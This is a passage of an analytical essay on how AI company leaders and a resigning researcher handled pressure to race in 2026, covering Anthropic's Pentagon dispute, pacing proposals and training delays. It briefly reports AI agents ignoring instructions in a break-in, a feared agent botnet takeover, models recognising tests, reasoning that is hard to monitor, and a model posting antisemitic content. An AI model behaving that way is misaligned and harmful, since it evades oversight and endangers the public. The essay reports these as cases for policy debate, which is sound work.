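On the day Anthropic published the new framework, Amodei was in Washington to meet Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, about two limits on the military's use of Claude that he refused to give up. The Defense Department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and was using Claude on classified networks. The department now wanted the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Hegseth gave the company until the evening of Friday 27 February to drop both limits.

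Amodei answered publicly on the Thursday. He said that Anthropic supported most military uses of AI and did not want to direct military operations. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current models too unreliable, and he offered to work with the department on that problem. On surveillance, he argued that "lawful" was not a strong enough limit. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department had threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, but Amodei replied, "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

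About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After it passed, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, a measure meant for companies that might let a foreign adversary into military systems. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with the many firms that also work for the military, so the refusal had put far more than one contract at risk. The same night, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said that it had secured similar limits. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures, finding them probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. Mowshowitz reports that in October Amodei still counted the dispute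 among the choices that had cost the company most.

Amodei was free to do what he thought right, so this was not moral distress in the narrow sense. He had the authority to refuse and he did, and the company suffered for it. A refusal that harms the company is better evidence of conviction than any essay, although this one also won Anthropic public sympathy. Still, two exceptions are few for someone who fears as much as Amodei does.

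The refusal is harder to reconcile with the replacement argument. Amodei builds frontier models partly because others would build them less carefully if he did not. By the same reasoning, he might have accepted the department's terms, since a less careful supplier could take over the work, and a rival did announce a deal within hours. In refusing, he behaved like Williams's George, who is reluctant to do work he opposes even if the job will go to someone worse. In the same week, though, Anthropic gave up its promise to stop training, arguing that rivals would not stop.

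Amodei could say that the department was asking Anthropic to take part in specific wrongs, while training a model is only a step towards harms that may never happen. He could also say that a public refusal changes what other suppliers dare to accept. Both replies are reasonable, but if publicly refusing the government can improve how other companies behave, refusing to train might do so too.

### Two reasons to slow down

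By the summer of 2026 Anthropic had suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI development across the field, loosely modelled on treaties that limited nuclear missiles. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told Scientific American that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

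In September Amodei himself wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace". He said two developments had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because models had become good at helping to build their successors. Left unchecked, this recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident. The damage was small, but Amodei argued that a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for instructions could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also refused to treat the break-in as another company's failure, since Anthropic had had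 similar but less severe incidents.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company would give embedded evaluators, such as staff of the testing organisation METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
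2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of agreement between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Nolan (2026) reported that the company had granted outside evaluators permanent access. By November the evaluators had begun work, and the White House accord recommended similar arrangements for the industry.

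Amodei opposed slowing down in 2023, when Bengio and others asked for a six-month moratorium, and he still thinks he was right. He asked then what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in instructive ways, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

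This argument is good for laboratory research but weaker for everything else a society might do with time. Amodei also wants a slower pace so that the public can deliberate about the technology, and that need already existed in 2023. Slow institutions are a reason to start early, and in June 2026 he had compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a wise tree so slow that it takes him a day to say hello (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*).

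David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, thought the September proposals had "the vague shape of a good idea" but that the details didn't work. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei cannot grasp that his moral concerns and his self-interest are not aligned. In Karpf's view, Amodei was worried enough to ask everyone to slow down but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between METR and the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, because banks listen to their supervisors only when the government can punish them, and METR cannot punish anyone.

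Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) describes how the founders of OpenAI and DeepMind set out to benefit humanity and came to depend on the money and computing power of Microsoft and Google. Anthropic now has public shareholders as well. Nolan (2026) writes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

### What Amodei asked of Congress in November

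Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, answers part of Karpf's complaint because it asks for government power. He proposes that a federal law should do at least five things:

1. Require companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents.
2. Require testing by government agencies or by outside organisations that they license.
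3. Require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Set a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.
5. Slow the frontier itself, by blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The speed limit would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. In the meantime, the company would have to rely on older models for its research, and people could study the new model before it began to influence its successor. Amodei prefers this to a ban on using AI in AI research, because companies have used models for mundane tasks such as filtering data for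 years, and it would be hard to say where a ban should begin.

He also wants the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), with states free to go further in most areas. Companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the law. Mowshowitz agrees strongly with both points. They are also a welcome correction to a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which leaked in the autumn and would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled that better too.

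### Six weeks, fourteen days and a hundred people

Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company had decided it needed better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. He said no incident had prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then, and has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse.

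Under the original safety framework, Anthropic would have had to stop if its safeguards fell short. In November it stopped because its leaders chose to, and they will also decide when the safeguards are good enough. The result may be the same this time, but outsiders can no longer hold the company to a rule that requires it to stop.

Anthropic will also observe its own waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may grow longer. It is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the period he wants the law to impose. Competition is the obvious reason for the difference, since a company that waited 90 days alone would give its rivals an advantage of nearly three months.

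The reported staff moves may matter as much as either delay. Constantin writes that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards in recent months, and that more than 100 others are moving now, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the larger move as a planned reassignment of engineers. The numbers match in both accounts, but both come from Amodei's essay, so the accounts do not confirm each other. Embedded evaluators could check the numbers by seeing who has changed teams and what they now do.

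Even if the numbers are accurate, headcount is becoming a worse measure of effort. According to Calvin's list, Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. If models do more of the work of improving models, a company can move people to safety without slowing its capability research much, as long as it doesn't move computing power too. Lifland therefore prefers a direct limit on the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

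He has also estimated how much time the various measures would buy. His group's model of AI progress predicts when AI will match the best human researchers, and so fully automate AI research, and when it will be able to do nearly all white-collar work. These are the median delays:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
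| Legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week pretraining delay, by contrast, pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the run can use what they learn in the meantime. A legal waiting period affects the research itself. All these forecasts are very uncertain, and Lifland generously assumed that the legal waiting period would apply to every small improvement in a model. The ranking of the measures is more credible than the exact figures, and the measure that made the headlines has the smallest effect.

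Amodei, by contrast, calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Lifland is considering how much later the danger arrives and Amodei is considering how much of its lead Anthropic gives up. If they are, the delay sets the company back substantially but gives the world little extra time, which is an argument for choosing a different measure.

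It is also unclear whether the delay was expensive. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would now use its computing power for later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Investors did not appear alarmed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors who expected the delay to hurt the company would have had little reason to buy.

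A few hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. They also called for evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI had been halting parts of its training since the summer, so Anthropic may have been following OpenAI on this practice, even though the timing makes it look like the race to the top at work.

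### Why he rejects a full pause

Amodei still holds that a full pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", he adds.

Lifland would reverse the order, with the United States pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He notes that Amodei mentions international coordination only sparingly in the second essay and seems to expect that a domestic slowdown can make the risk very small. If Lifland is right that safety needs many years, America's lead is too short,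 since Amodei himself puts it at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

The disagreement depends on how long alignment will take. If another year or two would be enough, Amodei can slow down within the lead that America and its allies have. If it takes ten years, only an agreement with China would provide the time, and the argument about authoritarian states becomes a reason to start negotiating early. Nobody has good evidence for either number, but it seems prudent for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe near one in five to assume ten years.

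RogerDearnaley defends Amodei with a wager. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and only 60% if anyone else does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet. But the 80% applies only if Anthropic gets there first. If it has, say, a one-in-four chance of doing so, the overall chance of a good outcome is:

(¼ × 80%) + (¾ × 60%) = 65%

Carrying on gains 5 percentage points over stopping, before anything is subtracted for how much Anthropic speeds up the race. The calculation also compares carrying on with stopping for good, whereas Lifland is asking for a pause that the government would lead and could end.

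Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible resembles the promise the company withdrew in February. But the old framework tied stopping to tests and safeguards that outsiders could look up, while the new statement depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and they have strong financial and personal reasons not to reach that belief. Rotblat could name the fact that would make him leave Los Alamos, but Amodei has not said what evidence would convince him that safe AI is impossible.

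### What Anthropic admits in Claude's constitution

Anthropic has been franker about all this in the new constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. The document, addressed largely to Claude itself, sets out at length the values and character Anthropic hopes the model will have, and the company also uses it in training. Carlsmith, the philosopher who left Open Philanthropy to work on Claude's character, wrote significant parts of it.

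In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic describes its position as a "calculated bet" that safety-focused developers should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless. The company concedes more there than Amodei does in his essays, writing that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing advanced AI quite differently, with more caution, less commercial pressure and more attention to whether AI systems have moral status. Competition, shortages of time and money, and an immature science shape how Anthropic treats Claude. The company acknowledges that "we are not creating Claude the way an idealized actor would" and that this could have serious costs from Claude's point of view. It also apologises to any of its models that it may already have harmed or wronged.

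Anthropic adds to that list of pressures that it takes "full responsibility" for its actions regardless. Without that statement, the list might read like the plea of Jameton's nurse. Anthropic presents its work as a choice made in bad conditions and accepts blame for what the choice may do, which is very close to what Walzer expects of a politician with dirty hands.

Walzer, though, thought that people who do wrong for a greater good should not only admit it but also suffer some penalty, and he worried that nobody was in a position to impose one. Anthropic has written its apology to a model that can neither accept it nor penalize the company. If the bet failed, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. The five principles Amodei has put to Congress would give their governments the power to refuse the bet, which they do not yet have.

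## Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk on joining a race they wanted slower

Amodei presents building frontier AI as a strategy he chose, whereas Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI say that AI development moved faster than they wanted. Hassabis would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer, and Musk warned of disaster for nearly a decade before he founded a company to compete. Both endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026. Hassabis has the stronger case that he was overruled, because he has answered to Google since 2014, while Musk controls his own company.

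### The slower path Hassabis describes

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. He told the Guardian, in an interview that Fanatical Futurist (2025) reposted, that if he had had his way, "we would have left [AI] in the lab for longer" and done more work like AlphaFold.

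Hassabis explained the idea more fully to Cleo Abram, the host of Huge Conversations, in April 2026. He said that ideally the best scientists would have worked together on the last stages of AGI, as physicists do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and made sure they understood each step. That might have taken a decade or two longer. In the meantime, specialised systems like AlphaFold could have produced new medicines, materials and sources of energy. This part of the plan answers a common objection to delay, that people will die of diseases AI could have cured. If specialised systems can find many of the cures, fewer people would die because of the delay.

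Hassabis sees some benefits in what happened instead. He told Abram that the "ferocious" commercial race has brought faster progress, and that the public can now use technology only three to six months behind what the labs have. He said this lets people adjust gradually, and that millions of users find faults that in-house testing misses. He called himself a pragmatic engineer who has to "deal with the world as we find it".

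Hassabis's preference for the laboratory also comes partly from hindsight. He admitted to Abram that DeepMind had expected language to need further breakthroughs, and that its researchers were too aware of their systems' flaws to see that people would find them useful. 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese history of the company, argues that he underrated language models. DeepMind's restraint before ChatGPT therefore came partly from misjudging a product. But he was already urging caution soon after ChatGPT appeared, when he argued against "moving fast and breaking things" in an interview for TIME's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*.

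### Who decided at DeepMind

According to 虎嗅网, Hassabis had given up nearly half of DeepMind for its first $2.3 million and was tired of repeatedly proving its worth to investors. He sold it to Google in January 2014 for $650 million, in return for computing power and the right to operate independently. The founders also got Google to agree to set up an ethics board and to bar any use of DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. According to Fortune's notes on a 2026 interview with him, Hassabis had turned down a higher offer from Meta. Accepting less money is some evidence that he cared about the terms, although Google's computing power was a good reason to choose Google anyway.

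The conditions proved hard to enforce from inside Google. Neither company ever named the members of the ethics board. For years DeepMind's leaders sought a separate legal structure because they believed no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting one, and that a body of mostly Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

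At this point Hassabis came closest to the position of Jameton's nurse. He and his colleagues proposed the arrangement they thought was right, and the people with authority refused. Resigning would not have achieved it either, because Google would have kept the technology and probably most of the staff. But unlike the nurse, Hassabis had negotiated the sale that gave Google its authority, and he had accepted promises that Google could interpret for itself.

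In April 2023, in response to ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and made Hassabis head of the combined unit. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, decided that Google would compete, but Hassabis could have declined the post. By taking it, he became responsible for Gemini, the model Google built to catch up, and so helped set the pace of a race he wished were slower.

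In 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. The decision was Google's, but Hassabis signed the public explanation with James Manyika, a senior vice president. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Nobody outside the company knows whether Hassabis had objected in private. He probably couldn't have saved the pledge, but he could have let someone else defend dropping it.

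In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, reporting to Pichai. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on the news. Investors also had model delays and other departures to worry about that day, but the fall suggests that Hassabis would have had some bargaining power had he threatened to leave. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was among the others leaving, and he told the New York Times that working outside a public company would let his new venture make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest.

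### A pause that everyone would have to join

Hassabis asked for a slower pace several times in 2026. In January he told Semafor, in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that component shortages might be "a good thing" if they delayed AGI, because people had so much to sort out first. A few days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. "I think so," he replied. In the same answer, given more fully in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he said that scientific collaboration as AGI approached had always been his dream.

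Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* described the message from Davos as "one of helplessness". Hassabis said that a pause would need international collaboration, and in the same week Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that the system for it was breaking down. Hassabis's condition describes a real obstacle, but it is also very easy for a company to accept, because a company that agrees to stop only once everybody else has agreed gives up almost none of its lead.

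Hassabis is better judged by what he has done to bring the condition about. On 12 September 2026 he wrote that Amodei's essay on pacing "points towards the right path forward", though the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted this as the fourth endorsement of a slower pace by a leading laboratory in nine hours. But Hassabis had handed over the development of Gemini five weeks earlier, and the post that Berkowitz quotes did not commit Google to anything. Altman, by contrast, had promised on the same day as the post to admit the same kind of embedded evaluators as Anthropic.

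DeepMind also opened an institute that month to study how AGI will affect society, and Hassabis is one of its three leaders. One of its first publications, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), was an essay by DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan. They warned that the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra was harder for people to follow than that of earlier models. They thought competition might weaken companies' incentive to fix this and that regulation could help. The warning is useful, but it concerns a rival's product, and they added that the industry could keep building more capable models if it designed them to be transparent.

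Hassabis has been ambivalent about regulation. In June he called for "smart regulation" that could keep up with the technology, as Stanford GSB (2026) reported. In October he told the Wall Street Journal that laws written before people understood the technology would almost certainly be wrong, and that wrong regulation was worse than none. He also said he now expected AGI within two to three years, down from the three to five he had predicted earlier in the year. These views are hard to act on together. If companies can slow down only together, governments are the most likely to bring about the agreement, but by his forecast they have very little time to study the technology first.

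### Musk from the demon to the pause letter

Musk has warned about AI for longer than most people who build it. In 2014 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon". In 2017 he told US state governors that it was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and asked for regulation. *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon’* (Pastis, 2023) describes these remarks alongside Musk's investments. He invested early in DeepMind, by most accounts out of concern for safety, and later said he fell out with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, because Page was "cavalier" about the technology.

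Google's purchase of DeepMind helped bring Musk and Altman together. In a May 2015 email that became public through Musk's lawsuit, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI on this replacement argument seven months later. Musk left the board in 2018. According to Transformer, Brockman says the two sides had already agreed to create a for-profit company and fell out over Musk's "draconian terms". Altman says Musk also surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI. Both men said this while defending themselves against Musk's lawsuit. If they are right, Musk objected more to who would control AGI than to building it.

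On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the letter that became the best-known call for a slowdown. In it, the institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a public and verifiable pause that included all the key companies. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and if the companies did not stop quickly, governments should impose a pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and Bengio, but no leading company stopped.

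Hassabis did not sign the letter, although it asked for much the same collective pause that he said in 2026 he would support. That May, he signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but did not ask companies to do anything.

Musk's signature is also weaker evidence than it looks. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he announced the company in July. *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023) quotes him calling it "definitely in competition" with OpenAI. Someone who wants everyone to stop can reasonably prepare in case others don't. But the letter called for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a company with no model was not going to train one within six months. The pause would have held OpenAI in place while xAI caught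 up, so signing required no sacrifice from Musk and might have helped him.

### Musk's reasons for building

One of the two main reasons Musk has given for taking part is that he cannot prevent AI. In June 2025 he told an audience at the start-up investor Y Combinator that it was happening whether or not he joined in, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. The following month, at the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity. He added that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

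Musk's other reason is that his AI would be safer. When he launched xAI, he argued that an AI built to be as curious as possible about the universe would preserve humanity, because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. Curiosity is a weak guarantee of safety, since biologists find mice interesting and still harm some of them in experiments.

In August 2026, Musk told staff at Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought, that AI would inevitably become too advanced for people to control. He said that SpaceX's AI division, which now includes xAI, therefore had to build it before anyone else. Landymore (2026), who describes the meeting in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, finds this senseless because it should not matter who builds something that nobody can control.

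Musk's argument would be coherent on a more charitable reading. If people are bound to lose control, the outcome then depends on the system's values, which its builder has shaped. A builder with better methods of shaping those values would then have a reason to be first. But Musk would need evidence that his company is better at giving models good values. Hetzner reports that the day before Grok 4 launched, Grok posted attacks on Jews on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler".

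The argument also depends on winning, because a builder who comes third adds pressure on the leaders without shaping the system that matters. In July 2026 Musk conceded that Anthropic was "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). Two months earlier, Krietzberg (2026), in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, asked whether a deal between SpaceX and Anthropic meant Musk was giving up the race in order to rent out computing power.

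In July 2026, Musk told the Economist that the leading AI companies should check the safety of each other's models. They would hold a call every few weeks and give rivals a week or two to examine each new model before its release. The government would step in only if a company ignored a problem that others had found. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, notes that xAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which six other companies already share information about threats. Rivals have the expertise to judge a model, as Musk says, but they would also gain from delaying it.

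Musk replied "Dario is right" about an hour after Amodei published his essay in September. He also repeated his view that AGI is a greater risk than nuclear weapons, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Berkowitz found the endorsement startling because Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had in fact signed one in 2023. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, points out that Musk gave up nothing by writing those three words. Two days after the essay, President Trump called the case for slowing down a "sick conspiracy", and three days after that Grech could find no defence of it from either Musk or Altman. OpenAI did pause training again later that month.

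### Whether "distress" fits

In interviews both men blame the race, but it limits each of them differently. Hassabis has a superior, Pichai, who could overrule him on independence, on weapons and on when to release Gemini, and since August someone else has run the model's development. He seldom names Google as an obstacle in public, but Hinton would not criticise Google either while he worked there, so Hassabis's silence is weak evidence that Google isn't one. Moral distress reasonably describes the years when he sought independence for DeepMind and Google refused it. It fits less well after 2023, and "regret" is the safer word for that period, because he took charge of the competing product, sees real benefits in how things turned out, and could have left, as Hinton and Dean did.

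Nobody at xAI can overrule Musk. *Elon Musk* (Booth, 2025) reports that xAI turned an abandoned factory in Memphis into the world's largest supercomputer in 122 days, then doubled the number of its processors to 200,000. No rival forced him to build that fast. Brown and Solbakk would call the race's inevitability a human constraint, and it does not stop Musk from halting his own training runs. On the evening Amodei's essay came out, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Musk could have done so more easily than either company.

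Musk may well be afraid, and in March 2023 he told a Tesla meeting that AI "stresses me out". But being "reconciled" to a bad outcome comes close to giving up the judgement that moral distress depends on, and Musk's account of himself is closer to fatalism. He also does not resemble Walzer's politician, who accepts guilt for what he chose. The mistake Musk has admitted to is leaving OpenAI before it succeeded, for which he called himself "a huge idiot".

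## Jacob Coxon and the resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon was a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic. He had no authority over what either company trained or released. On the evening of 8 September 2026, he announced on X that he had resigned because neither company was acting responsibly. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, including several earlier that year, but none had drawn such a large audience or such open agreement from colleagues who stayed.

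### What Coxon argued

Coxon made his statement in seven posts, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes several of them. He began by accusing both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He expected AI systems to soon be able to "hack anything" and to acquire real power and resources. In the third post, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately".

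He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. In the fifth post he objected to a private company launching the final stage of AI development from its Slack, the office chat program. In the sixth he said a remedy might require sacrifices, such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

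Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure around it but did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out. Researchers see the danger, but they continue because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He concluded that private companies should not make this decision alone.

He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but that he expected it to happen because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. This can be consistent with his statement that neither company is acting responsibly, since a company can follow all its own safety procedures and still be wrong to take part in the race.

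Coxon also said that models were becoming harder to monitor as they improved, and that this, together with the pressure to win, was his breaking point. He said the models "know when they're being tested" and think about it. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during it, so a good result is weaker evidence that the model will behave well afterwards.

Coxon fits Jameton's definition better than any of the chief executives do. He thought the work should not continue under these conditions, and he had no power to change them. But nobody had forced him into pretraining, the work that most directly makes models more capable, and he had moved to Anthropic only that year.

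### What it cost him and how far it spread

Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any of their equity vests. Coxon told Axios that he had been there for four months, but according to paddo he joined only in July, and some critics put his stay at six weeks. By any of these accounts, he left with no Anthropic shares. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that the company was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

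Kokotajlo had risked equity he had already earned at OpenAI, whereas Coxon gave up shares he would have earned by waiting two more months. Coxon's career may be the larger sacrifice, because he said he was leaving the industry. Leike, by comparison, moved to a rival within two weeks of resigning from OpenAI.

Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, which could give him a financial motive to damage its main competitor. However, he criticized OpenAI at least as harshly, and a ban on improving models would probably reduce the value of his remaining shares. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he is sincere, though it doesn't show whether he is right.

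The Associated Press reported that his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, according to paddo. X counts each time it displays a post as a view, so fewer people than that saw it. Leike's resignation post in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views.

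paddo attributes the difference to the colleagues who confirmed Coxon's account. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) puts more weight on timing, because the American public had turned against data centres since February. Publicity helped too. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, which suggests that Coxon had planned the announcement with journalists.

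None of these explanations makes his warning more or less likely to be true. Lichtenberg describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whether it is true or false.

### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10% and admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

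Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that human extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He thinks nobody yet knows how to align such systems reliably, and that current techniques only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

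Marks was giving his impression and cited no survey. Senior staff may worry more because they see more unreleased work, or because those who joined Anthropic early already feared AI. If Marks is right, the people at Anthropic with the most power to stop the work are also the most afraid, so it can't be continuing because worried researchers answer to managers who don't understand the danger. This differs from Jameton's example, in which the nurse disagrees with the physician about the treatment.

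Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September and told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". As paddo observes, the two men agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon was willing to consider a ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

### What "above 10%" means

Hubinger's figure is a credence, a number that expresses how strongly a person believes something. There are no past cases of superintelligence to count, so the figure is based on Hubinger's judgement of arguments and experiments. It is not an Anthropic forecast, and The Next Web notes that some serious researchers put the chance at effectively zero.

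The next ten years will barely test it. Suppose that another researcher puts the chance at exactly 1%, that Hubinger's figure is exactly 10%, and that an observer begins by thinking the two figures equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, the first researcher will have given that outcome a probability of 99% and Hubinger 90%. The observer's confidence in the 1% figure should then be:

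0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%

It began at 50%, so ten years of survival would barely support either researcher over the other. Weather forecasters earn trust by making thousands of predictions that people can check against the weather, but nobody can build such a record for human extinction.

Part of the 10% may also reflect ignorance. On the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel observed that people who study threats to human survival tend to worry most about the threats that are hardest to analyse. Someone hearing of such a threat for the first time might reasonably give it a probability of about 10%. Hubinger has studied this threat professionally, so his figure is more than a first reaction, but the threat is still very hard to analyse.

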